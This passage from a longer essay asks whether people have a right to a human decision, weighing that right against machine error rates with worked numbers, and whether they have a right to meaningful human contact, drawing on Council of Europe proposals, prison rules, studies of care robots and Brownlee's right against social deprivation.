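Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims to decide. Its officials would get 1,200 wrong and a machine would get 800 wrong. If officials decide every claim, the agency makes 400 more mistakes than if the machine decided them, or one extra mistake for every 25 claims.

Suppose officials make 400 more wrong decisions than a machine would in 10,000 cases. Let *h* be the value to one person of having a human decide, and *c* the harm of one wrong decision. Officials are worth having only if 10,000*h* is more than 400*c*, so *h* has to be more than a twenty-fifth of *c*. If the decisions were prison sentences and each mistake added a year, having a human judge would have to be worth more than about two weeks in prison to each defendant. People would disagree strongly about whether it is worth that much.

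The agency can also let the machine decide first and give a human hearing to anyone who appeals. Suppose 600 of the machine's 800 errors are wrongful refusals. If half of those people appeal and 80 percent of them win, the hearings correct 240 errors. Of the 3,000 people the machine correctly refused, a tenth appeal and a tenth of those win, which adds 30 errors. The agency ends up with 590 errors after 600 hearings, far fewer errors than its officials would have made by deciding all 10,000 cases.

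This comparison is a little unfair to the officials, because people could appeal against their decisions too. Suppose three-quarters of the officials' errors are also wrongful refusals, and appeals have the same results.

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful awards | All errors | Appeal hearings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, no appeal | 600 | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| Machine, then appeal | 360 | 230 | 590 | 600 |
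| Officials, no appeal | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Officials, then appeal | 540 | 329 | 869 | 740 |

With appeals on both sides, having officials make the first decision leads to 279 extra errors, or about one for every 36 people. The number of extra errors has fallen by almost a third, so someone who thought two weeks in prison too much to accept for a human first decision might agree to ten days.

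### What the sum leaves out

Of the 360 people who remain wrongly refused, 300 never appealed. If education affects who appeals, as Huq suspects, some groups will suffer more than others. Suppose that half of the 600 people wrongly refused at first are used to dealing with bureaucracy and 80 percent of them appeal, while only 20 percent of the other half do. The total is still 590 errors, but 108 people in the first group and 252 in the second are left without care they qualify for.

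Appeals can also make matters worse, as Huq argues in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. In the example, this happens if a far better machine wrongly refuses 60 people instead of 600. On the same assumptions, 30 of them appeal and 24 win, but the 3,000 correct refusals still produce 30 undeserved wins, so appeals add six errors. Someone who cared only about accuracy would then abolish appeals. But this count treats two very different mistakes as equal, and someone else might say that getting 24 disabled people the help they need is worth 30 unnecessary awards.

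Huq's own example of a terrible machine is MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. It accused people in 40,195 claims between 2013 and 2015, and about 85 percent of the accusations were false. When staff worked with the system, roughly 44 percent were false, which Huq calls not much better than a coin toss. He concludes that the state should have asked whether any affordable system could detect fraud reliably, and that audits would serve people better than individual appeals. Still, that gap would mean about 4,100 fewer false accusations in every 10,000, so it is hard to say that the staff made no real difference.

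The sum also fixes the number of claims at 10,000. Huq notes elsewhere that machine decisions make it cheaper for the state to use its power, so the state may use that power more, as the Australian government did with Robodebt. If the invented agency saved so much on staff that it began reassessing everyone twice a year, its more accurate machine would make 1,600 errors a year, compared with the officials' 1,200. On the other side, the sum ignores waiting, and someone whose correct award takes eight weeks to arrive may go without help in the meantime.

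Finally, judging accuracy requires knowing which decisions were wrong, which is possible when the rules give an answer. But Atay Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, follows the philosopher Ruth Chang in arguing that many choices have no correct answer. Suppose you cannot rank a career as a musician against one as an accountant. If they were exactly equal, another $500 a year for the accountant would settle it, but usually it doesn't. Since neither career is better and they are not equal, you have to commit to one, and in doing so you decide what sort of person to be. Kozlovski thinks a machine cannot do this for you.

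His account works well for careers. He also applies it to societies, which may have to choose between helping the worst off and helping those who would benefit most. But when an agency decides Dobbs' hours, the commitment isn't hers, no matter who makes it, and it isn't obviously the nurse's either. The argument gives citizens and legislators a strong reason to set the programme's priorities themselves, but much less reason to have a person apply them to each claim.

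### From no weight to a veto

Huq and Coglianese come closest to giving a human decision no weight of its own. Their view does not always favour machines, and in Dane County it would have meant keeping the judge. But it does imply that an agency with two equally good systems should choose the cheaper one without further consideration.

A modest alternative is to prefer a human decision only when accuracy is about equal. This would hardly ever affect the choice between whole systems, because two systems are almost never equally accurate, and in the invented office it would simply favor the machine. It matters more for groups of cases within a system. Suppose the machine marks 1,000 of the claims as doubtful and gets 400 of those wrong, while officials would get 420 wrong. Giving them to officials adds 20 errors, one for every 50 people, and means that humans decide the cases that need the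 most thought. Posner wants something like this for close calls, with a person tossing the coin "so we can argue about it". His point seems to be that a human choice stays open to public criticism. That may be true of an appeal court whose opinions people read, but few people will ever argue about a claim for home care.

Others think a human decision has weight even when the machine is clearly better, and that the amount depends on the kind of decision. Tasioulas would give it little or none in diagnosing cancer and a good deal in criminal sentencing. Higher stakes don't necessarily strengthen the case for a human judge, because they also make mistakes worse. If a decision matters ten times as much, the value of having a human decide (*h*) and the harm from mistakes (*c*) may both rise tenfold. The case improves only if *h* rises faster, as it might when a decision blames somebody. Cancer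 diagnosis and sentencing both have very high stakes, but only sentencing involves blame. Kozlovski also rejects stakes as the dividing line, since we already let machines drive cars and judge loans.

With a weight of this kind, the case for keeping officials can disappear as machines improve. Suppose the agency decides that a human decision is worth a tenth of the harm of an error. That comfortably justifies using officials who make 1,200 mistakes when the machine makes 800. If next year's machine makes 100, the officials will make 1,100 more errors, or one for every nine people, and the agency ought to dismiss them even though its values haven't changed. Advocates of a right usually want protection that doesn't lapse as the technology gets more accurate.

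Having a human decide can also be a moral disadvantage. The philosopher Jens Christian Bjerring and his co-authors argue that it is bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing, which gives us a reason to prefer machines where the risk of wrongdoing is high. On this view, an agency that spares an official from wrongly refusing a dying man does the official some good. That seems right, but it would be strange to give the official's interest much weight in deciding the man's case.

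Susienka takes the strongest position in favor of human decisions. In her abstract she writes that in some cases, especially where life or liberty is at stake, even a correct machine decision "would itself be an injustice". Courts have already set some similar limits. Huq recounts that in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community, and its ruling made no exception for very accurate scores.

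Defenders of a ban can point out that the law often gives up accuracy for other values. A court may exclude reliable evidence because the police found it in an illegal search, and let a guilty man go. But that rule protects the defendant and can harm the public, whereas a ban on machine sentencing would make some defendants serve longer than they should, out of a respect they might not want. Barring machines only from decisions that go against someone would be easier to defend. In the invented office, the machine could then approve 6,400 claims and officials would decide the 3,600 it would have refused, so no claim would be refused without a human decision.

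Letting each person choose between a human and a machine puts the risk on those who choose the human. It would let the offenders Mandeep Dhami worked with have the human judge they wanted. People can choose sensibly only if they are told the true error rates and waiting times for both, and an agency that would like to close its offices has an incentive to make the wait for a human long. Choice also gives people with bad claims a reason to ask for a human that has nothing to do with dignity, since officials would approve 300 of the 3,200 people in the example who don't qualify, while the machine would approve 200. When a decision involves two parties, such as a landlord and a tenant, they may choose differently.

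### What people say they want

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 Americans about one of four situations each. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an employee to make the assessment, and for an automated system to make it. The table gives the share who found each at least somewhat acceptable.

| Decision | Human | Automated |
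|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Medical insurance | 49.0% | 48.0% |

People preferred the human in every case except insurance, where there was no significant difference. The gap was much wider for jobs and mortgages than for prison, although philosophers tend to think a human decision matters most in sentencing. The wording may explain some of this, because the human in the prison story was an employee estimating the risk of reoffending, not a judge. Many respondents disliked that idea too.

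The reasons they gave were mostly about getting the decision right. Some said a person could see that a gig worker or a recent immigrant might be reliable without a long credit history, or that somebody with a bad record had changed. Others worried that staff would be prejudiced or under pressure to meet quotas. When some of the participants had to choose between an accurate system and an unbiased one, most chose accuracy, including 80 percent in the prison story. Bosri and colleagues did not tell people how often the human or the machine would be wrong, so anyone who preferred the human because humans notice more might switch if they learned that the staff in a particular office notice no more than the machine.

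*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports an experiment that told participants how often each hiring system made mistakes. It showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of systems and asked which they would prefer to be judged by. The systems varied at random in how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, whether a human made the final decision, and other features such as an appeal. Having a human decide raised the chance that people chose a system by about 27 percentage points, while cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent raised it by about 28. Wang and colleagues warn against treating these figures as an exchange rate, but they are hard to explain if people care only about mistakes. Offering an appeal raised the chance by about 16 points, and the effect was no larger when the system made more errors.

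Such results still don't show how much moral weight a human decision should have. Some litigants would prefer a judge of their own race, but a court has no duty to satisfy that preference. An agency can use preferences to decide what to offer when offering it costs little, but a right requires an interest that would justify imposing expenses or wrong decisions on other people. Respondents may also doubt the stated error rate, or believe that a person would notice that their case is an exception.

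Surveys also average the answers of people with very different amounts to lose. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) asked 987 Americans to choose between public servants and a faster but less accurate AI program for deciding welfare claims. Answering for themselves, people would on average accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. The fifth of the sample who were claiming welfare were about six points less willing than the others, on a 100-point scale, to hand the decisions over. A government that based its weights on the average would mostly be using the preferences of people the decisions don't affect.

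## The proposed right to meaningful human contact

When Arkansas cut Tammy Dobbs' care from 56 hours a week to 32, she lost 24 hours a week of both help and another person's company. She would have lost just as much company if a nurse, rather than an algorithm, had set the same figure, so a right to a human decision would not have protected her from this, though a right to meaningful human contact might have.

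### From a Dutch report to the Council of Europe

*Human rights in the robot age* (Van Est and Gerritsen, 2017) proposed two new rights: a right not to be measured, analysed or coached by digital technology, and a right to meaningful human contact. A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had asked the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies how technology affects society, for a report on robots, AI and human rights. The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union and oversees the European Convention on Human Rights.

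Van Est and Gerritsen presented the right to meaningful human contact as a reading of an existing right. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, and they took respect for family life to include the chance to form and develop relationships with other people. They had in mind settings where contact is central, such as elderly care, child-rearing and prisons. When they discussed judges, they wrote instead of "meaningful human control", a term also used in the debate about weapons.

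They argued that human contact keeps people well and that people who deal mostly with machines may lose the skill of dealing with one another, a loss they called social and emotional deskilling. They also cited the view that caring for others is a responsibility that a society should not hand to machines. They suggested only that the Council of Europe "could clarify" in which settings, and to what extent, people have a right to such contact.

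Family life is an odd basis for the proposed right, since Dobbs and her carer are not family. A year later, the European Union's ethics advisers listed the ability to form relationships under private life instead, which would better suit a childless widow and the woman who helps her dress.

In the Assembly committee's own report, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*, the French politician Le Déaut (2017) drew on the Dutch work and saw some good in care robots such as Alice, a Dutch robot that asks elderly people whether they have phoned their family lately. But he warned that a vulnerable person might come to think of a robot as a grandchild and lose interest in their real grandchildren. He also thought that mechanical feeding could be degrading, because it gives people no say in how they eat. How much say they have depends on the device. Someone who controls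 a feeding arm herself can have dinner with friends without an assistant beside her, and may enjoy the evening more.

Le Déaut's report contains two different versions of the right. Its heading describes a right to choose between human contact and a robot's help, while the text below says that care tasks requiring emotional, intimate and personal involvement should be reserved for people. A woman who would rather have a machine wash her could choose that under the first version but not under the second.

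In Recommendation 2102, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2017) proposed guidelines on recognising a right for elderly and disabled people to choose, in care and assistance, "to have contact with a human being rather than a robot". This is easier to apply than the Dutch proposal, but it leaves out children and prisoners. A right to choose is also of little use to a toddler, or to someone with dementia who believes the robot is her grandson. Other people would have to make sure they had company, and the recommendation does not specify who.

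The Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe (2017), which represents member governments, replied in October 2017. It "noted" the proposals and asked its human rights committee to consider the point about elderly people when it next looked at a 2014 recommendation on their rights. It also suggested guidance on how disabled people could get access to care robots and benefit from them fully, on equal terms with others. That guidance would concern access to robots, whereas the proposed right was to refuse them, but a disabled person might reasonably want both at different times of the day.

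The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the EU, was similarly cautious. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) suggested only that "consideration may be given to the ongoing debate" about the two Dutch rights. The group was firmer elsewhere in the statement, where it held that human dignity depends partly on our relations with others, so people must be able to know whether they are dealing with a machine.

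### What counts as meaningful

Prison law already used the phrase "meaningful human contact". The United Nations' minimum standards for prisons, revised in 2015 as the Nelson Mandela Rules, define solitary confinement as holding a prisoner for 22 hours or more a day "without meaningful human contact". The rules forbid solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row. The Council of Europe's prison rules, revised in 2020, require prisons to offer anyone they separate from other inmates at least two hours of such contact a day. Mulgrew (2023), in *Human Rights Spotlight*, points out that neither set of rules defines the phrase.

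*Essex Paper 3* (Penal Reform International and the Essex Human Rights Centre, 2017) defines meaningful human contact, drawing on a meeting of experts to interpret the Mandela Rules. The contact must be face to face, without physical barriers, more than fleeting, and open to empathy and real dialogue. It must also go beyond what prison routine, criminal investigations or medical necessity require. Pushing a food tray through a cell door does not count, and neither does shouting between prisoners through the vents. Staff, other prisoners, relatives and friends can all provide meaningful contact.

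The experts set the standard this high because isolation does severe and lasting damage. They list anxiety, depression, paranoia, psychosis, self-harm and suicide among its effects. The word "meaningful" is meant to stop prisons from counting every glimpse of a guard towards the two hours.

Elderly people in care face a similar problem, but the prison definition does not fit their situation well. Much of the human contact in a care home takes place while somebody is being washed, dressed or fed, all of which is routine or medically necessary. If none of this contact counted, a home with kind and talkative staff could fail the test, but if all of it did, a carer who washed a resident without a word would pass. A better test would be whether the carer and resident had any real exchange, whatever else was going on at the time. The demand for direct contact also looks too strict for someone whose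 daughter lives abroad and rings every evening.

By this standard, a care home can deprive its residents of contact even if it uses no robots. The Assembly's wording doesn't cover a carer who works in silence, because that carer is human. The Dutch phrase, "meaningful human contact", at least gives the resident grounds for complaint.

### A care home, a cell, a court and a helpline

In a care home, human contact and a human decision are easy to tell apart. A computer might decide that a resident gets help at eight and again at six, while her carers sit on the bed and talk to her, so she has plenty of human contact without a human decision. In another home, a manager considers each resident carefully and decides that a machine will do all the lifting, feeding and reminding, which leaves the residents with little human contact.

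Contact also builds up over time, unlike decisions. Missing one Tuesday visit because a carer is off sick doesn't deprive anyone of a relationship, but missing a year of them can. Any carer can provide contact, whereas a decision about Dobbs' hours has no force unless the official making it has authority over them.

A prison governor who reads a man's file, thinks it over and orders him into isolation has made a human decision, but the man is left with nobody to talk to. If the prison then puts a language model in his cell, he can talk all day, which may be much better than silence. Under the Mandela Rules he is still in solitary confinement, because the model is not human. That seems right even if the conversations help him, since a prison that could count them as human contact would have a cheap way to keep people isolated for months.

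A right to contact adds least in courts. Defendants want a judge to listen to them, but not to relieve loneliness, and a hearing of a few minutes will not maintain their social skills. Contact could even do harm there. A friendly court officer who gently explains a sentence chosen by a machine offers real contact, but may also make machine sentencing seem more acceptable than it is. Chen and colleagues' warning about human-washing applies here, even though the officer need not deceive anyone.

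Someone who rings a helpline about failed broadband and asks to speak to a person usually wants someone who understands the problem and can fix it. A person reading from a script may be no better than the chatbot. European consumer law already treats requests for a human this way in one area. A 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, which has applied since June 2026, lets customers using online tools such as chatbots ask for a human being before they sign a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. The purpose is to help customers understand what they are buying, not to relieve loneliness.

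Still, some people get most of their human contact from small exchanges. A widower may speak to the pharmacist on Monday, the bank clerk on Wednesday and the receptionist at the surgery on Friday, and to almost nobody else. If the pharmacy, bank and surgery all replace these staff with machines, he may go a week without a conversation. None of them owed him company, so it is hard to see against whom he could claim a right.

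The line between making decisions about people and interacting with them is not always sharp. In *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, the international lawyer Yuval Shany observes that a system that only interacts with people still makes decisions along the way, such as how much support to offer each patient or pupil. He thinks that the rights to refuse an automated decision and to know when one is talking to a machine may lead to a broader right to deal with human beings. He argues that knowing one is talking to a machine is not much use to someone who cannot ask for a human instead.

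Shany accepts that not every preference deserves to be a right, that film recommendations are too trivial to matter, and that many people would rather deal with a machine. He traces the demands for human contact and for a human decision to the same worry, that machines lack feelings such as empathy and solidarity. That may be so, but the two demands differ in practice. An agency that hired kind people to answer the telephone would help its lonely callers, but not a woman who wanted a person to decide her hours.

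### Two contented residents

If contact matters only because it keeps people well, a machine that kept them equally well would be an adequate substitute. We can adapt the matched cases to test this. Two women in the same home report the same level of contentment every day for a year. Each afternoon, one spends an hour with a volunteer, and the other spends an hour talking to a robot that remembers her stories and asks about her knees. Is the woman with the robot missing anything?

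By stipulation, she isn't missing any wellbeing. She may be losing some skill with people, if the robot never sulks, interrupts or needs anything from her. The clearest difference is that the volunteer knows her. If she failed to appear one afternoon, he would wonder where she was, and if she died he might go to the funeral. She can also help him, for example by advising him about his divorce, and her help would matter to somebody.

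In *A Right to Opportunities for Meaningful Relationships*, Couto builds on the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee's right against social deprivation and distinguishes between basic social interaction and meaningful relationships, either of which social rights might protect. A care home can guarantee conversation by employing people to chat with residents. It cannot order anyone to become a friend, but it can make friendship more likely by keeping the same staff on the same corridor and letting visitors stay late.

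Members of the Dutch public have recently discussed this difference at length. For the Rathenau Instituut's *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?* ("How many pixels is a hug?"), published in June 2026, researchers held day-long panels of 48 people each in Groningen and Rotterdam. They also held 14 shorter sessions with about 130 people in places such as schools and libraries. Some of these sessions were with people who have mild intellectual disabilities.

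Participants were open to technology that connects people. They would accept a chatbot as a therapist if its use was temporary, supervised by professionals and based on proven methods. Digital friends and partners made many of them uneasy or indignant. They said that relationships between people matter because both sides can share experiences and feelings, which a machine only simulates. They also worried that people used to a companion that never disagrees would get worse at coping with friends who do.

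The organisers chose people with varied backgrounds and gave them time to think, so the sessions are good evidence of what people find at stake but weak evidence of how many would agree. The Rathenau Instituut itself cites research in which some users preferred their virtual companion to their human friends. These users are not obviously confused, though a companion designed by a company to keep them talking is not a neutral guide to what they need.

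The institute has also broadened its policy advice since 2017. It still wants systems that respect individual rights, but it now also recommends limits on the commercial exploitation of intimate relationships and asks the government to tackle the loneliness that makes digital companions attractive. These measures would help the widower more than a right to human contact that he could enforce against his pharmacist.

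### What robots do for lonely people

The evidence on wellbeing comes mostly from studies of robots in care homes and older people's own homes. Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, give a rough picture. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026) covers symptoms such as agitation, anxiety and apathy, using six studies with 650 people in total. *Wired for companionship* (2025) covers loneliness in later life. *Digital bridges to social connection* (2025) separates petlike robots from talking robots. The table gives the average improvement in standard deviations, which allow comparison between different questionnaires.

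| Robots and outcome | Studies | Average improvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care robots, agitation and similar symptoms | 6 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 |
| Social robots, loneliness in later life | 19 | 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.92 |
| Robot pets, loneliness | 2 | 1.17 | 0.11 to 2.24 |
| Talking robots, loneliness | 2 | 0.08 | −0.48 to 0.64 |

An improvement of 0.44 means the average person with a robot did better than about 67 percent of people without one. That would be a worthwhile gain, but results varied so much between studies that the researchers predict an effect in a new setting anywhere from −0.42, a moderate harm, to 1.30, a very large benefit. The biggest gain came from a four-month trial of a robot pet in care homes, while another trial found no reliable difference in agitation.

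The loneliness figure of 0.59 is less reliable than it looks because only eight of the 19 studies had a control group. Researchers tend to recruit people who are feeling lonely at the time, and some of them will feel better a month later anyway. In the comparison of pets and talkers, each figure comes from two studies, and the average across all four was not statistically significant.

A robot seal that cannot speak seems to do more for loneliness than a robot that holds a conversation, which is surprising if the difference is real. One possible reason is that people stroke a robot pet and show it to their neighbours, which gives them something to talk about with each other. Le Déaut mentioned research in which the seal, called Paro, seemed to strengthen social ties among elderly people. The difference may not hold for the language models of 2026, which talk far better than earlier machines.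 The studies also covered different groups, as one of the two on talking robots involved younger people with mental health difficulties.

Individual trials show why it is hard to say what a robot replaces. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* (2026), researchers randomly assigned six facilities to give residents with dementia sessions with the robot Paro either once or three times a week for a month. Among the 85 participants, the more frequent sessions reduced the burden on carers by about 3.3 points on a questionnaire. Residents' symptoms improved by about 2 points, which could have been due to chance. The researchers attributed this uncertain result to the trial's small size, and they may be right, but so far the clearer benefit went to the staff.

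An easier day for the staff can also be good for residents, because carers who are less tired may stop to talk. But the manager may instead decide that the home needs fewer carers. A month-long trial is too short to find out which will happen.

Another trial, described in *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (2026), followed 103 nursing-home residents while researchers introduced a companion robot called Kabochan and then took it away. Carers' distress fell while the robot was there, and the symptoms returned once it was gone. This is decent evidence that the robot caused the change, and a reason to be cautious about removing one. The review also notes that studies in this field rarely measured loneliness.

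People can enjoy a companion robot that does nothing measurable for them. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* reports on five women aged between 85 and 90, with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, who each kept a small talking robot at home. Their scores on psychological scales showed no consistent improvement, but they liked the conversations, and four of the five wanted to continue. Five cases prove very little about the robot's effects, but they do show that asking people whether they want the robot can produce a different answer from asking whether it makes them less lonely.

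The newest evidence on generative AI companions is also mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in that half than in the other. In a study of a companion robot that runs on a language model, 17 people in London and eight outpatients in Osaka liked the idea of company but complained about delays and shallow conversation. Some feared it would replace human contact.

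These studies mostly involve older people who received a device from researchers. They provide little evidence about a healthy thirty-year-old who pays for a digital girlfriend, or about someone like the security guard in Guangdong, who was worse off for having had an attentive listener for months.

### When the alternative is nobody

Defenders of care robots object that for many people the alternative to a machine is being alone, and that keeping robots out does not by itself give them human contact. AGE Platform Europe's *Assistive technologies and robots*, about a 2017 report by the UN's independent expert on older people's rights, lists the pressures on care as ageing populations, too few health workers and tight budgets.

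The research supports the objection up to a point. *Digital bridges to social connection* compared robots with no treatment, which is the relevant comparison for a man who would otherwise have nothing. But a robot that is better than nothing may still be much worse than a weekly visitor, so the study's figures are not enough for a government deciding whether to replace the visitor.

It also matters why no human carer is available. Suppose Arkansas had offered Dobbs a talking robot for the 24 hours of care it withdrew. Officials could truthfully have said that the robot was better than nothing, but the alternative would have been nothing only because the state had withdrawn the care. A state that decides not to pay for carers is in a different position from an island with no carers to hire, although carers' pay is often part of the reason for a shortage.

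Machines can also bring people closer. *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) describes a trial with 73 lonely people over 65 who lived alone in and around Tokyo. For four weeks, people in one of the two groups had a small humanoid robot that reminded them of daily tasks and relayed conversations with human operators or their families. Such a robot is more like a telephone than a substitute for a friend, so a right to human contact gives nobody a reason to object to it.

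Robots could also free carers to spend more time with the people who most want human company. Suppose a council can pay for 1,000 hours of visits a week for 500 people who live alone, which is two hours each. It offers everyone a robot in place of one of their two hours, and 300 accept. That frees 300 hours, so the other 200 can have three and a half hours each. Everyone gets the option they chose, and the total amount of human contact is the same.

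The scheme goes wrong if the council keeps the 300 hours as a saving. People who accepted the robot then have one hour each while those who refused it still have two, and the council has an incentive to oversell the robot. People who are confused, shy or used to going without would probably be the first to say yes. A right to choose does not prevent this, because everyone who lost an hour agreed to it.

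A guaranteed minimum would do more. The European Prison Rules, which are only recommendations to governments, set it at two hours a day, or 14 a week, for a prisoner whom the authorities keep apart from the others. The invented council gives a pensioner two hours a week. The gap has some justification, because the state locked the prisoner up and is accountable for what happens to him there. A woman who cannot get out of bed without help may see even fewer people than he does, but nobody has locked her in, so anyone who thinks the state owes her company needs a different reason.

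## Whether either right is a human right

One such reason would be that company is a human right, which the pensioner would have whether or not anyone had locked her in. A human right is a weighty right that everyone has as a human being, and that states have duties to respect and protect. Governments may restrict most human rights, but only by law, for a strong reason and no more than necessary. If company is a human right, a state could not end the pensioner's visits just because a robot was cheaper.

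### What a claim has to show

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a human right, but a claim that meets these four conditions has a good case on most accounts.

1. It protects an interest that everyone has.
2. The interest is important enough to put other people under duties.
3. Those people can carry out the duties at a cost that it is reasonable to ask of them.
4. Existing rights do not already protect the interest well enough.

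James Griffin took a strict view of which interests count, arguing in *On Human Rights* (2008) that human rights protect our standing as agents who can form an idea of a worthwhile life and pursue it. Tasioulas allows several kinds of interest, and Couto agrees with him that one value is unlikely to explain every human right. A right to company is easier to defend on this broader view. *Human Rights and the Minimally Good Life* also points out that theories that tie rights closely to choice have trouble accounting for people who cannot choose for themselves. A toddler or a woman with advanced dementia needs company as much as anyone.

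Joseph Raz held that someone has a right when some aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for holding another person to be under a duty. A strong interest is not always sufficient. A man with failing kidneys has a very strong interest in getting one of his cousin's, but few people think she owes it to him, because that would be asking too much of her. The burden a duty would impose therefore affects whether the right exists at all.

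James Nickel thinks human rights secure only the conditions of a minimally good life. He derives them from four claims that nobody has to earn, which are to have a life, to lead it, to be free from severely cruel or degrading treatment, and to be free from severely unfair treatment.

The condition about existing rights reflects a worry that the lawyer Philip Alston raised in 1984, in *Conjuring Up New Human Rights*. He thought that United Nations bodies were proclaiming new rights with too little scrutiny, which threatened the credibility of established ones, and he proposed a procedure for quality control. People now call this problem rights inflation, by a loose analogy with printing money. Recognising a right to a clean environment does not make it easier for a government to torture people, but courts and monitoring bodies have limited time, and a vague new right gives them a poor standard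 for judging anyone. The condition concerns legal recognition more than morality. If an existing right already covers the pensioner's claim, she still has a human right to company, but she has less need of a new treaty.

### The case for a right against social deprivation

In her 2013 article *A Human Right against Social Deprivation*, Brownlee defends a right that would cover the pensioner. She defines social deprivation as a persistent lack of minimally supportive contact with other people, whatever the deprived person's income.

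Brownlee's argument starts from the premise that everyone has a right to whatever a minimally decent life requires, including a real prospect of enjoying their other human rights. Nickel would accept something similar, but she objects that he then concentrates on economic problems such as hunger, preventable disease and exclusion from work. Money does not reliably bring company, so a pensioner can have enough food and heating and still be alone.

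The next premise is that a minimally decent life requires adequate contact with other people. Brownlee argues partly that, without it, people can fail to develop or can lose the abilities they need to use any of their rights. Children who get too little care and attention may never fully recover. Prisoners who have spent a long time in solitary confinement describe sleeping more than twelve hours a day, forgetting things they knew, and lacking the energy to read or eat. In a US military study of about 140 naval aviators held prisoner in Vietnam, the men reported that isolation was as agonising as any physical abuse. Brownlee also argues that contact, unlike money, is good in itself, because being with other people is part of what a decent life consists of.

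The argument from abilities is strong for infants and isolated prisoners but weaker for ordinary loneliness. Brownlee cites research by the neuroscientist John Cacioppo and others that links chronic loneliness with depression, the progression of Alzheimer's disease and early death. Lonely people's blood pressure can be up to 30 points higher than other people's. These are associations, and illness can also make people lonely by keeping them at home. A widower who eats every meal alone can still vote, sue his landlord and go to church, so he has not lost his other rights. For him, the case rests mostly on the claim that company is itself part of a decent life.

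Some people would dispute that, since some recluses are contented. Couto answers a similar objection by saying that the right protects opportunities, which people may decline. Freedom of religion still has a point even though atheists stay away from church. Brownlee likewise accepts that nuns and explorers may choose isolation, though she is wary of calling it a choice when someone is escaping from hostility. Not just any company satisfies the right. She compares housing a prisoner with a deranged inmate to offering a starving person contaminated water.

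She concludes that people keep this right whatever they have done, as they keep the right to a fair trial. The right depends on need, and a man does not need company any less after committing a crime. This also explains how the pensioner, whom nobody has confined, can have the same claim as the prisoner, even if the state owes the prisoner more.

### Who owes the company

If the pensioner has a right to company, somebody has to provide it, yet most of us think people may choose their own friends. Brownlee replies that responsibility for company can be divided, as we accept it is for food. A hungry man has a right to eat, but not a right to eat at his neighbour's table. Everybody has a reason to care whether isolated people get company, but only particular people and institutions have the job of providing it. If they fail, responsibility spreads to others who are well placed to correct the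 failure.

The carers in these institutions can be people who need company themselves. The Nyumbani Village, which grew out of a hospice in Nairobi, brought together 750 orphans and 250 older people who had lost their children to AIDS. The older people cared for the children and gained a family of sorts.

The philosopher Laura Valentini illustrates the objection about compulsion with a character called Grumpy Gertraud. For no apparent reason, Gertraud bullies people, spreads vicious rumours and complains constantly, so nobody wants to be her friend. Couto replies that the right cannot guarantee a relationship, only the opportunity for one. That is fair, but the opportunity may be worth little to Gertraud if everyone turns her down. A state can at least guarantee her visits from someone employed to make them. This compels nobody, because a visitor who gets tired of her can resign and the agency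 can send somebody else. Basic contact is therefore easier to enforce than friendship, even if friendship matters more, as Couto believes.

Providing visitors for isolated people costs money. Brownlee supposes that neglecting these people costs society at least as much as helping them, but she gives no figures. Some of the duty takes little money to meet, since a hospital can let relatives stay late and a prison can stop using isolation as a punishment. Poor countries can do both, so the right does not depend on a generous welfare state.

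Another objection is that talk of rights is out of place in a family. A mother might be hurt to learn that her son visits only because she is entitled to his visits. But she can have the right without ever mentioning it, and Brownlee thinks the right matters most for people who have no family to rely on.

### Company and care by machine

Brownlee's 2013 argument does not cover companion robots. A robot might keep someone well, as it did for one of the two contented residents. But if company is in itself part of a decent life, the robot would also have to be company in the relevant sense.

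Brownlee (2020), in *Being Sure of Each Other*, gives a reason to doubt that a robot could meet the need for human contact. She holds that people need a secure tie to at least one other person. According to Couto, she also defends a separate right to contribute to other people's survival and well-being. The care home resident who advises her volunteer about his divorce is exercising that right, and she cannot do the same for a robot, which has no life that could go wrong. Couto thinks contribution is not essential. She describes being friends with Elizabeth, who has so many good friends that one more hardly benefits her. The friendship may still be precious to Elizabeth's friend. But Elizabeth, unlike a robot, chose the friendship and can be glad or sorry to see her friend.

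So people have a good claim to some human company, but it does not follow that they have a claim to a human being for any particular task. A woman whose daughters visit every day is not socially deprived if a machine washes her, so Brownlee's argument does not help her if she would rather have a nurse. Yet in 2017 the Council of Europe's Assembly proposed a right to insist on a person in care. The woman can already refuse to let the machine touch her, as she can refuse medical treatment, but to demand a nurse instead she needs a further argument about intimacy or dignity.

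Existing law protects the interest in company only in some situations. Brownlee found few international documents that mention isolation. One, the European Social Charter, includes a right to protection against poverty and social exclusion. The UN convention on disability gives disabled people access to the personal assistance they need to live in the community. It would be little use to Tammy Dobbs, because the United States has signed but not ratified it, and it does not settle who or what should assist her. *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (Shany, 2025) points out that disabled people might cite this provision to demand AI systems. The rules on meaningful human contact cover prisoners in isolation. The widower has no protection that specific, which leaves room for a new right, provided it is a right against isolation and not against robots.

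### Shany's case for the right to a human decision

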